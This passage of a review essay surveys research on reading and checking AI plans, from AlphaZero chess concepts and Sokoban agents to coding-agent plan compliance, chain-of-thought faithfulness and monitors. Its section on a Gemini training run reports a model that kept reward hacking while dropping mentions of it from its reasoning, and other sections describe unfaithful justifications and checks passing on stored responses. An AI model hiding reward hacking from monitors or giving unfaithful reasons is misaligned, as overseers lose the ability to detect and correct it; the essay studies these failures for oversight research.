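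Suppose a network had just two activations, with values (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 1) in the rejected one. Weights of (1, 0) give scores of 3 and 1, as required. The second activation needs no weight because it is the same in both lines. The two layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each. (Taken literally, the formula also has a useless solution in which every weight is zero, so a working version has to rule that out, for example by demanding a minimum gap between the scores.)

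Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the inequality is reversed, because the concept should score lower along the chosen line. Schut and colleagues dropped a pair of lines when the two had nearly the same value and the search had explored them to a similar extent, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

They also tested whether such directions affect play. They pushed AlphaZero's activations towards the concept for a known strategic theme, and the network then solved more puzzles with that theme. They ran this test on concepts that people had already labelled, not on the new ones.

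### Keeping what is teachable and new

The search produced many directions that were familiar or applied to only one position. To favour difficult ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The first was *teachability*. For each concept, they collected example positions in which the inequalities held. They then looked for a student that did not yet know the concept, meaning an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the examples. They trained the student on some examples and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's examples improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

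The second was *novelty*. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from grandmasters' games. From each set they extracted a list of basic patterns in the activations, and tried to rebuild the concept's direction from the first *k* patterns on each list:

novelty = (error with patterns from human games) − (error with patterns from AlphaZero's games)

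The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The measure compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a concept that passes may not be new to a grandmaster. Three of the four participants solved at least a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching.

### A bishop move with a hidden purpose

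In one of the puzzles, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster who saw it moved the bishop to the square e3, following the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moves it to g5 instead. Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3.

This leaves the black pawn on h6 and Black's king more exposed, although it looks like a wasted move because the bishop ends up on the square the grandmaster chose. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, an exchange players avoid because it trades nine points for six by the usual count. White is better off after the sacrifice because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be losing.

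Like the generator van, the bishop move therefore creates a condition that a later step needs, and someone who sees only the list of moves cannot tell why it is there. After studying AlphaZero's continuations, the grandmaster wrote that the move "is clever as it provokes h6", adding that the pawn on h6 spoiled one of Black's plans and gave White's pawns a target. This is causal reconstruction because the grandmaster explained what the step is for.

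### The test with four grandmasters

The 2023 paper thanks the participants by name. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the strongest players in the world. Each received three or four concepts, different from those the others received, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. *Before study*: they chose a move in each puzzle.
2. *During study*: they saw the same puzzles again, with AlphaZero's move and some of the continuations its search had considered.
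3. *After study*: they chose moves in new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody told the participants which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any of the concepts to them. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
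| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The PNAS article gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together, the four solved 25% of the puzzles before study and 47% afterwards. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on the concept behind the bishop move before study and two of four afterwards.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one case, a grandmaster seems not to have learned a concept that involved gaining space while a pawn down. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the concept, but afterwards rejected its move in another because Black could try to hold on to the extra pawn.

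Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe the gain as statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. The number of puzzles solved rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, and ordinary variation between concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be significant, but by a much narrower margin.

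The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but there were so few per concept that a handful of easier ones in the second test could explain much of the gain. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so a smaller gain could mean either that the concept was harder or that the player learned less. The scoring could also understate learning, because the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played a different one.

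The study's biggest weakness is that it had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying the positions may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, although they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. They could have had a second group study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with their machine students. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the concepts contributed. The grandmasters also saw only positions and good continuations, which any chess player can get from an engine. The researchers used interpretability only to choose which ones to show, and the grandmasters never saw the directions found inside the network.

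That selection may be valuable, because a million unsorted games don't show a learner which twelve positions share an idea. But Schut and colleagues admit that what the positions have in common isn't always clear, and that their own descriptions may miss part of a concept. The participants were also as well prepared as any learners could be. The test required them to choose a move, not play on from it, and the chess partnership experiments showed that these can be very different tasks.

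### Reading a plan and changing it

Other researchers have asked whether a network contains a plan. They often use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict something, such as a future move, from the network's activations. A successful probe is not enough to show that the network has a plan, because the network may never use the information the probe picks up.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of how language models write rhyming couplets, distinguishes places in the network that are compatible with planning from those that are causally active. A place is compatible with planning if a probe there can predict the coming rhyme much better than probes at other places can. It is causally active only if replacing its activations with those from a run heading for another rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme. Such interventions give the strongest evidence of planning.

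In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) intervened on the activations of Leela, the engine that served as the strong partner in the chess experiments. They switched off its search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so researchers can alter the activations for one square at a time.

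In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though nothing is going to h4 yet. The test had three steps:

1. Make a copy of the position with one small change that alters Leela's preferred move but hardly affects a weaker version of the network.
2. Run Leela on both positions.
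3. Run it on the original again, but replace the activations for one square with those from the changed position.

Replacing the activations for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In one of the middle layers, the average effect was enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations for the next most sensitive square, excluding the changed square and the first move's own square, would have cut it only to about 37%.

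Jenner and colleagues also found a route this information takes through the network. A single number, out of about 1.5 million of its type, controls how much information one part of the network passes from the third move's square to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that number to zero reduced the correct move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

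They chose positions that favoured look-ahead, keeping only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. They also followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compared alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

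However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated these analyses on other puzzles and concluded that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead. An observer who found the right continuation inside the network could therefore still mispredict its move.

### A plan drawn on the board

The clearest example of a plan inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get one permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure or a model of how the game works.

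Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaces a blocked route with a longer one. The arrows became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

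To test whether the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the agent's activations at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. If the plans were only a by-product, the agent should still have taken the short route.

Changes to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the changes succeeded in 80.6% of trials and the random patterns in 4.1%. The researchers had thus edited the agent's plan inside the model, and the agent carried out the edited plan.

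A supervisor could probably read such a map of arrows at a glance, and it shows the plan before the agent moves. But nobody in the experiment used the arrows to judge, predict or repair anything. The arrows were also unusually easy to extract because the network's activations are laid out like the board, and the researchers had guessed correctly which two facts to look for. A hospital's supply schedule may have no obvious equivalent of a square on the board.

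### Planned words in language models

Language models write one short piece of text at a time, so it was unclear whether they prepare for words further ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. They found candidate rhymes already active at the line break, before the model began that line.

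The researchers then altered the activations that represented the planned word. The model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it. The second effect makes this look like a plan, because it shows that the earlier words were there partly to prepare for the last one.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning more strictly. In *forward planning*, a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to write something that prepares for that word. Hanna and Ameisen tested for both in open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

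In the simplest task, a model must continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" will follow. In models that got this right, setting the features for "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely. In models that got it wrong, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. The largest of these models usually chose "an" when it was correct, while the smallest always chose "a".

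Couplets were much harder. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another. In the larger models, the line then ended with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. But the words before it led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models represented a rhyme in advance but mostly did not build the line towards it. Boosting particular words in simple stories did produce some longer preparation, but rarely.

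*What's the plan?* (2026) uses simpler interventions that can be applied to many models, and it finds differences even between models of similar size. Changing the activations at the line break alters the rhyme in Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, but not in Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion. A tool that finds the plan in one model may therefore have to search a different place in another.

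These methods can currently find only short plans: a few moves in chess, a route on a small grid, or a word or short phrase in a language model. The models studied are also much smaller or older than those behind current agents. Hanna and Ameisen's method requires auxiliary networks trained to translate each model's activations into readable features, and few large open models have them. Hanna and Ameisen say researchers could start from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, and trace its causes backwards, but few have tried this. Anthropic says its own method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

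### When the model is wrong about the world

Suppose a language model made the vaccine plan, and researchers showed that a representation of the power cut in its activations led it to include the generator van. If the electricity company has moved the power cut to Thursday, the van may be unnecessary, and researchers could not learn of the change by studying the activations.

This problem is easy to miss in chess and Sokoban because the network sees the whole board and the rules never change. A plan that works in the network's representation will usually work in the actual game, unless the network has miscalculated. In the clinic, a representation can be clear and drive the model's choice but still be out of date.

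The discovery could still help someone with information the model lacks. An operator who has heard about Thursday could reject the plan after learning that it depends on a cut today. But researchers would have to find the relevant representation and put it into words before the van leaves. A sentence from the planner stating its assumption would take far less work, but it would help only if it matched what drove the choice.

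### From one model to a system of agents

A plan may also come from several models working together. One agent reads the notices, a second makes the schedule, a third books the van, and each uses software tools and stored notes. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) give three reasons to think that explaining each part separately will not explain why such a system failed.

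One explanation method highlights parts of an image, another highlights words, and a log lists actions. These explanations share no common scale for deciding whether a failure came from misreading an image or from choosing the wrong tool.

Errors also take time to show. In the vaccine example, the first agent might misread the date of the power cut. The second would then make a sensible schedule for the wrong day, and the third would book the van to match. An explanation of the booking would not reveal the error, because the third agent did its job properly with the information it had. To find the error, someone would have to trace back through the whole run.

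Finally, a system may serve many users at once. If a van is missing, an agent might have made a bad decision or another request might have taken the van first, and thousands of separate explanations won't show which of these happened.

Zhu and colleagues also criticise SHAP, a popular technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a result by comparing results with different inputs left out. This works when the remaining inputs can still produce an answer, but it makes little sense for a chain of agents in which the scheduler can do nothing without the agent that reads the notices.

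They offer no experiment to support their argument, which probably overstates the difficulty for simple systems. If every agent recorded which facts it used and where they came from, an investigator could trace the wrong date from the booking back to the notice. That record would resemble the causal links in older planning programs, but it would not explain why the first agent misread the notice, so research on individual models would still be useful. Zhu and colleagues propose testing new tools on systems with planted faults, and judging the tools by whether people can predict, prevent and diagnose failures. Both would improve on measuring how well an explanation matches the model.

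### A model that teaches its user

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model explains itself to the user over a conversation. The model offers explanations without waiting for the right question, and builds a picture of what the user knows and finds confusing. The user in turn comes to understand the model better. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which open up the model and study its parts.

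One of their examples extends the AlphaZero study, which Been Kim also co-wrote. A future chess tutor might work out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres. It could then introduce an idea that has no human name, label it something like "super_chess_37", set suitable puzzles and answer questions. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study, by contrast, saw a fixed set of continuations and could not ask what would happen if they played their own move instead.

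Conversation might also make model reconciliation easier, since the model could ask the clinic's manager whether they had heard about the power cut.

Kim and colleagues describe the examples as hypothetical and acknowledge the method's weaknesses. It depends on a cooperative model, and a model that was trying to mislead its user could use its picture of the user to do so more effectively. A conversation can also miss important behaviour because nobody asks about it. They consider inspective methods a better fit for safety-critical work, such as checking a model for hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two approaches, by questioning a model while researchers alter its activations and checking whether its answers fit the effects.

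Conversational explanations are also hard to evaluate because the user's questions shape them, so two people may receive quite different explanations from the same model. Zhu and colleagues object that this makes it hard to reproduce results and isolate causes. That seems manageable with enough participants. Researchers could randomly assign users to a conversation, a fixed explanation or no explanation, then have everyone repair the same broken plan. The conversations could vary freely because researchers would score the repairs.

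The more serious objection is that a fluent explanation may not describe the computation that produced the plan. A chess player can test some of a tutor's claims by playing out the moves. The clinic's manager can ring the electricity company to check that there will be a power cut, but the company can't confirm that this is why the model sent the van.

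## Is the plan people are shown the plan the machine follows?

An operator can understand a displayed plan perfectly and still be wrong about what will happen, because the agent may depart from the plan. Suppose a language-model agent books the vans and couriers itself. The manager approves the four steps, knowing what each is for, but the agent then gets an error from the depot's booking page, drops the generator and moves on to the courier.

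The agent may also follow the plan exactly but give a reason that is not *faithful*, meaning that it doesn't match what drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose it writes that the van is there because of the power cut, when it actually adds a generator to every vaccine delivery. Today's delivery succeeds. But when the electricity company moves the cut to Thursday and the manager tells the agent, it sends the van anyway. A log of the agent's actions would reveal the dropped booking, but in this case the log would match the plan.

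### Coding agents with a standard plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured departures in agents that fix bugs in real software projects. The agents ran on SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. Its standing instructions include a plan with four phases:

1. *Navigate*: find and read the relevant code.
2. *Reproduce*: write a test that fails because of the bug.
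3. *Patch*: edit the code.
4. *Validate*: run that test and new ones on the edited code.

Nothing forces the agent to follow the plan. The researchers collected 21,120 runs with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the bugs came from a standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and the rest from a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. The agent had the standard plan in one of the eight settings and no plan in another. Two settings left out a phase (reproduction or validation), two added one (running the project's existing tests, or summarising the changes), and one moved patching before reproduction. The last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

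Liu and colleagues scored compliance as

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once. Order is the largest share of the plan's phases whose first occurrences follow the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does things that aren't part of any phase. An agent that only navigates and patches gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for an overall score of 0.63.

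The order score can penalise harmless changes. In the vaccine plan, the courier can set off before the generator van without affecting any causal link, but that order would lower the score to 0.75.

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. On the harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average, though this comparison used only 31 bugs.

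Successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. The other two models showed no clear relationship between compliance and success, and GPT-5 mini's failed runs were, if anything, slightly more compliant. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard bugs and took shortcuts on easy ones, where the bug report often gave the location of the fault.

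### When departing from the plan helped

All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan than with it. But they also fixed some bugs only without the plan, 96 in total if each model's bugs are counted separately. That number fell to 31 when the researchers counted only bugs with consistent results across repeated runs.

In these cases, the plan included an instruction to reproduce the bug, but the agent wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without the instruction, it skipped the test and wrote the right patch. Liu and colleagues warn that the models may have seen some of the solutions in training, so these successes don't prove that skipping the step was good judgement.

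Agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the researchers deleted the reproduction step from the instructions, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often than they did with no instructions, and they fixed notably fewer bugs. The displayed plan therefore influenced the agents even though they didn't follow it exactly. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first, but its success rate fell somewhat.

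Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models. Measured compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3, so the reminders may have helped mainly by keeping the agents on the task.

An operator who stopped an agent every time it departed from the plan would therefore lose some good repairs, and they can't use the compliance score to decide which departures to stop. An agent that skips reproducing the fault because the fault is obvious gets the same score as one that skips that step and patches the wrong file.

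### Agents that declare their own plan

The coding agents received their plan from someone else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write their own. Each agent chose one of four planning modes before it started:

- *Predefined*: write all the steps in advance and don't revise them.
- *Sequential*: carry out one step, look at the result and revise the rest.
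- *Hierarchical*: divide the task into subgoals and hand them to separate workers.
- *Search*: write several plans, try each and keep the most promising result.

In one condition, the agent then worked through the task one action at a time, with its plan available only as text. In another, a separate program for each mode controlled the order of work, so the agent couldn't abandon the structure it had declared. In a third, the agent had no plan.

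A rule-based checker counted a text plan as kept only if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between. The table gives the range across three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and the success rates for DeepSeek only.

| Benchmark | Runs that kept the text plan | Success with no plan | Success with the text plan | Success with the best enforced mode |
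|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulation) | 22–27% | 44% | 48% | 92% |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 28–45% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 12–25% | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 42–68% | 46% | 47% | 58% |

On three of the four benchmarks, agents departed from the plan in most runs. Having a text plan made little difference to the DeepSeek model's success.

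Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline is expected because a plan counts as followed only if the agent carries out every step in order. An agent with an 85% chance of carrying out each step in order would follow 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans, a gentler decline than the one on ALFWorld.

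These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 runs, the checker's agreement with two human raters was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters' agreement with each other was barely higher, at 0.35. It is evidently hard to decide whether an agent has kept to its plan, even with the full record.

The jump from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld may not come from sticking to the plan, because the best mode there was search, which gets several attempts. The predefined mode, which follows a fixed plan, reached only 56%, while the sequential mode, which revises the plan along the way, reached 63%. All three models did better on ALFWorld with the sequential mode than with the predefined one, but on SWE-bench two of the three did better with the fixed plan.

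Enforcing a plan's structure also doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete the plan. In hierarchical mode, the DeepSeek model succeeded on 84% of ALFWorld tasks but completed every declared step on only 37%. It must often have reached the goal with steps left over, much as PLANEX skipped steps that had become unnecessary. A manager who judged runs by whether every step was completed would therefore count many successful runs as failures.

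### Shortcuts that disappeared from the text

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A supervisor can read it to look for the reasons behind a plan, and companies use other models, called *monitors*, to search it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that a monitor detected cheating on coding tasks much better when it could read the reasoning than when it could see only actions and outputs.

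That advantage depends on how developers train the model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalized *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quotes a more detailed passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its reward hacking.

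During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell only from 89 to 80. The model seems to have written much less about its hacks without hacking less, so someone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

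In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although we can't tell from two runs how large the effect would be in other models. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The same could happen with a planning agent. If developers penalise it for writing "I couldn't confirm that the power will stay on, so I assumed it would", it may learn to leave out the sentence and keep making the assumption. The manager would then not see the one line in the reasoning that could have prompted a call to the electricity company.

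### How faithful written reasoning is now

Written explanations carry some information about what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether one model could predict another's behaviour better after reading the other model's explanation. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, but even the best ones corrected only about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Chains of thought gave similar results. Because the readers were models, the gain for human readers could be larger or smaller. Faithfulness improved with model size, but only up to a modest level of ability.

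A chain of thought can also reveal a departure from instructions and make it look responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which models were supposed to stay faithful to a source text but sometimes overrode it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's chains on opposing sources, the model justified the override, for instance by calling the source misinformation. GPT-4o, a much older model, usually failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning the override. A reader could catch Claude's departures by comparing the reasoning with the original instruction, but without that instruction the reasoning would look careful. To catch GPT-4o's, the reader would have to check the output against the source.

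The reasoning of the most recent models may be harder to read. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about monitoring their models' reasoning. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative.

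These reports concern monitorability, which is broader than faithfulness. Davies and Bearman divide it into five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the text must be readable, and it must match the model's actual computation. A monitor must also be able to catch harmful behaviour by reading the text, and must do better with the text than with the model's actions alone. No company reports indicators for all five, and each uses its own private tests, so outsiders can't compare the models' faithfulness.

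### Testing a stated reason

An operator can check some reasons without opening the model. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a test that changes whatever the reasoning calls decisive. For the vaccine plan, the test would have three steps:

1. Find the factor that the agent says decided the matter, which is the power cut.
2. Give the agent the same problem with the cut moved to Thursday.
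3. See whether the generator disappears from the plan.

An agent that adds a generator to every delivery would fail the test. The manager would need to repeat the test a few times because models' outputs vary from run to run, but software could do this in the background before the van leaves.

The test covers only the factors that somebody thinks to change. Suppose the agent sends the van partly because of the power cut and partly because it favours the depot's own vehicles over a generator next door. If the power cut were moved, the agent would no longer send the van, so the stated reason would pass the test, but the test would not reveal the preference.

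Researchers could test whether the power cut affects the plan by altering the model's representation of it, as they did with the Sokoban agent's route, and seeing whether the plan changes. They might also find an influence inside the model that neither the agent nor the manager had mentioned. But existing methods recover only short plans, and a clinic that rents its agent from a software company has no access to the model's activations.

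### Checking actions against the plan

A person or program can catch an agent's departure from the plan by comparing the plan with a record of what the agent did, even without knowing the agent's reasons. The surrounding software, rather than the agent, must make that record. Comparing them is difficult after a long run, which can produce far more records than anyone will read.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied how well models can do this reading for people. They tested eight models as monitors on three kinds of software task, with 100 examples of each:

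- *Missing requirements*: the researchers deleted conditions from a task's documentation, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer specified.
- *Silent swaps*: they made five changes to a program that contradicted its documentation but still passed its existing tests.
- *Real complaints*: the monitor saw a real session with a coding agent, up to the point where the user objected to something, and had to identify the decision that needed checking.

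The researchers also built a tool that organises the evidence before the monitor reads it. It groups each request in an agent's run with the actions that followed and the agent's response, and links related groups. Every item keeps a reference to its place in the original record. The tool uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so it can't invent a plausible account of what happened.

On the real complaints, monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 51% of sessions when reading the raw record and 56% when given the organised evidence. All eight models improved, but they still missed the evidence in over 40% of sessions. Length was a large part of the problem. Using raw records, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third. The tool added about 11 points for the longest.

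On the silent swaps, the average score for locating the changed code rose from 0.41 to 0.56 with the tool, while the score for explaining the change rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. A monitor like this can direct a person to the right place, but the person may still have to work out why the change matters.

The researchers also connected the review system to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent had switched to a different procedure after a failure, which changed how it randomised an experiment. In another, checks of an online service had passed only because the software reused stored responses instead of contacting it. Codex told the user about the key problem in all five cases with the review system and in none without it. Five chosen cases can't show how often the system would miss a problem or raise a false alarm, and the study didn't test whether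 people made better decisions with it.

The stored responses show why a log entry marked "passed" isn't enough. The green ticks in the web agents' checklist had the same weakness. A useful checkpoint requires external evidence, such as a fresh reply from the service or a call from the driver confirming that the generator was delivered.

Checkpoints also work better if they test conditions instead of steps. The coding studies found that agents often depart from a plan harmlessly, and sometimes usefully, so people would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every departure. PLANEX avoided this by testing only the facts that the rest of the plan needed. For the clinic, the checkpoint might test that a generator with enough fuel is connected by 10:15, whether it came from the depot or the shop next door.

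Someone still has to choose the right condition. A checkpoint that tested only whether the refrigerator was running at 10:15 would pass even if the agent had never booked the van, because the mains power would still be on.

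## Does it help to change who does which part of the planning?

The main hope behind team design is that people who help make a plan will find it easier to choose a good checkpoint, because they have already had to work out what each step needs. In most of the experiments described so far, a machine finished a plan and a person then tried to make sense of it. Team design has the person do part of the planning, so that they learn how the plan works while making it.

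### What joint work requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes what people and machines need to work together. They must commit to a shared goal, be able to predict each other's actions, and be able to redirect each other. They must also maintain common ground, which is the knowledge that each can rely on the other to have.

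Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned similar ideas into a method for designers. It has three requirements, and each applies in both directions:

- *Observability*: each party can see what the other is doing and what it knows about the task. The clinic's manager can see that the generator van has left the depot, and the program finds out if someone plugs the refrigerator back into the wall.
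- *Predictability*: each party can rely on the other's next actions when choosing its own. The manager knows that the program won't send the van elsewhere at ten o'clock without warning, and the program has a realistic idea of how long the staff need to connect a generator.
- *Directability*: each party can change what the other does. The manager can tell the program to use the generator next door, and the program can ask the manager to check the fuel.

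Most research on explanation deals with only half of the first requirement, which is what the person can see of the machine.

The designers list the subtasks and ask who can do each one, who could help, and what the helper would need to see, predict or change. Some help is essential because the program cannot do the subtask itself, such as starting a generator. Other help only makes the work more reliable. For example, the program can read the electricity company's notice by itself, but the manager may have heard that the power cut has moved to Thursday.

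The case for team design is strongest when an operator lacks several things at once. Explaining a power cut to clinic staff doesn't teach them to start a generator. A manager who takes part in the planning can mention that nobody there knows how to start one, before the program makes a plan that depends on it. The manager also sees some of the alternatives that the program rejects and can supply facts that it lacks, all without access to the model's internals.

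### Thirty pilots and three planning tools

The most informative test of this idea is more than thirty years old. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights that were heading into bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each used one of three versions of the same software, with ten pilots per version:

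- *Sketching only*: the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The program worked out the time, the fuel and the best altitudes.
- *Suggestions on request*: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the program for the shortest route within those limits.
- *Automatic suggestions*: the program also proposed a route as soon as the case began, looking for one with no turbulence and no rain.

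All three versions showed the same maps of the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead, and all let pilots sketch routes. They differed in how much of the route-finding the program could do and whether it made the first proposal.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the choice described.

| Case | Choice | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestions |
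|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program's route, which passed close to the storm but was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | A slower route south of the storm | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | A risky route between two severe storms, which the program suggested | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | A slightly faster route on the side towards which the storm was moving | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In case 1, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Six of the ten pilots who sketched stayed further from it than the program's route did. Six of that group also worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one of the ten in each of the other groups.

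### Why sketching drew attention to the forecast

A pilot who sketches a route has to decide repeatedly where to go next. Partway around the storm in case 1, pilots had to choose between continuing north of it and turning towards the destination. They zoomed in on a map that showed the shorter leg passing close to the forecast storm. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north than predicted, and chose the longer leg.

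Of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions, 18 looked at the program's whole route on a map of the country and decided it was fine. They had the same forecast as the others but never had to choose between those two legs. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, because it describes what the pilots did but doesn't explain why the same forecast raised doubts in one group and not in the others.

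Similarly, a clinic manager who had to choose a power source for each hour until noon would have to consider whether the mains would still be on at eleven.

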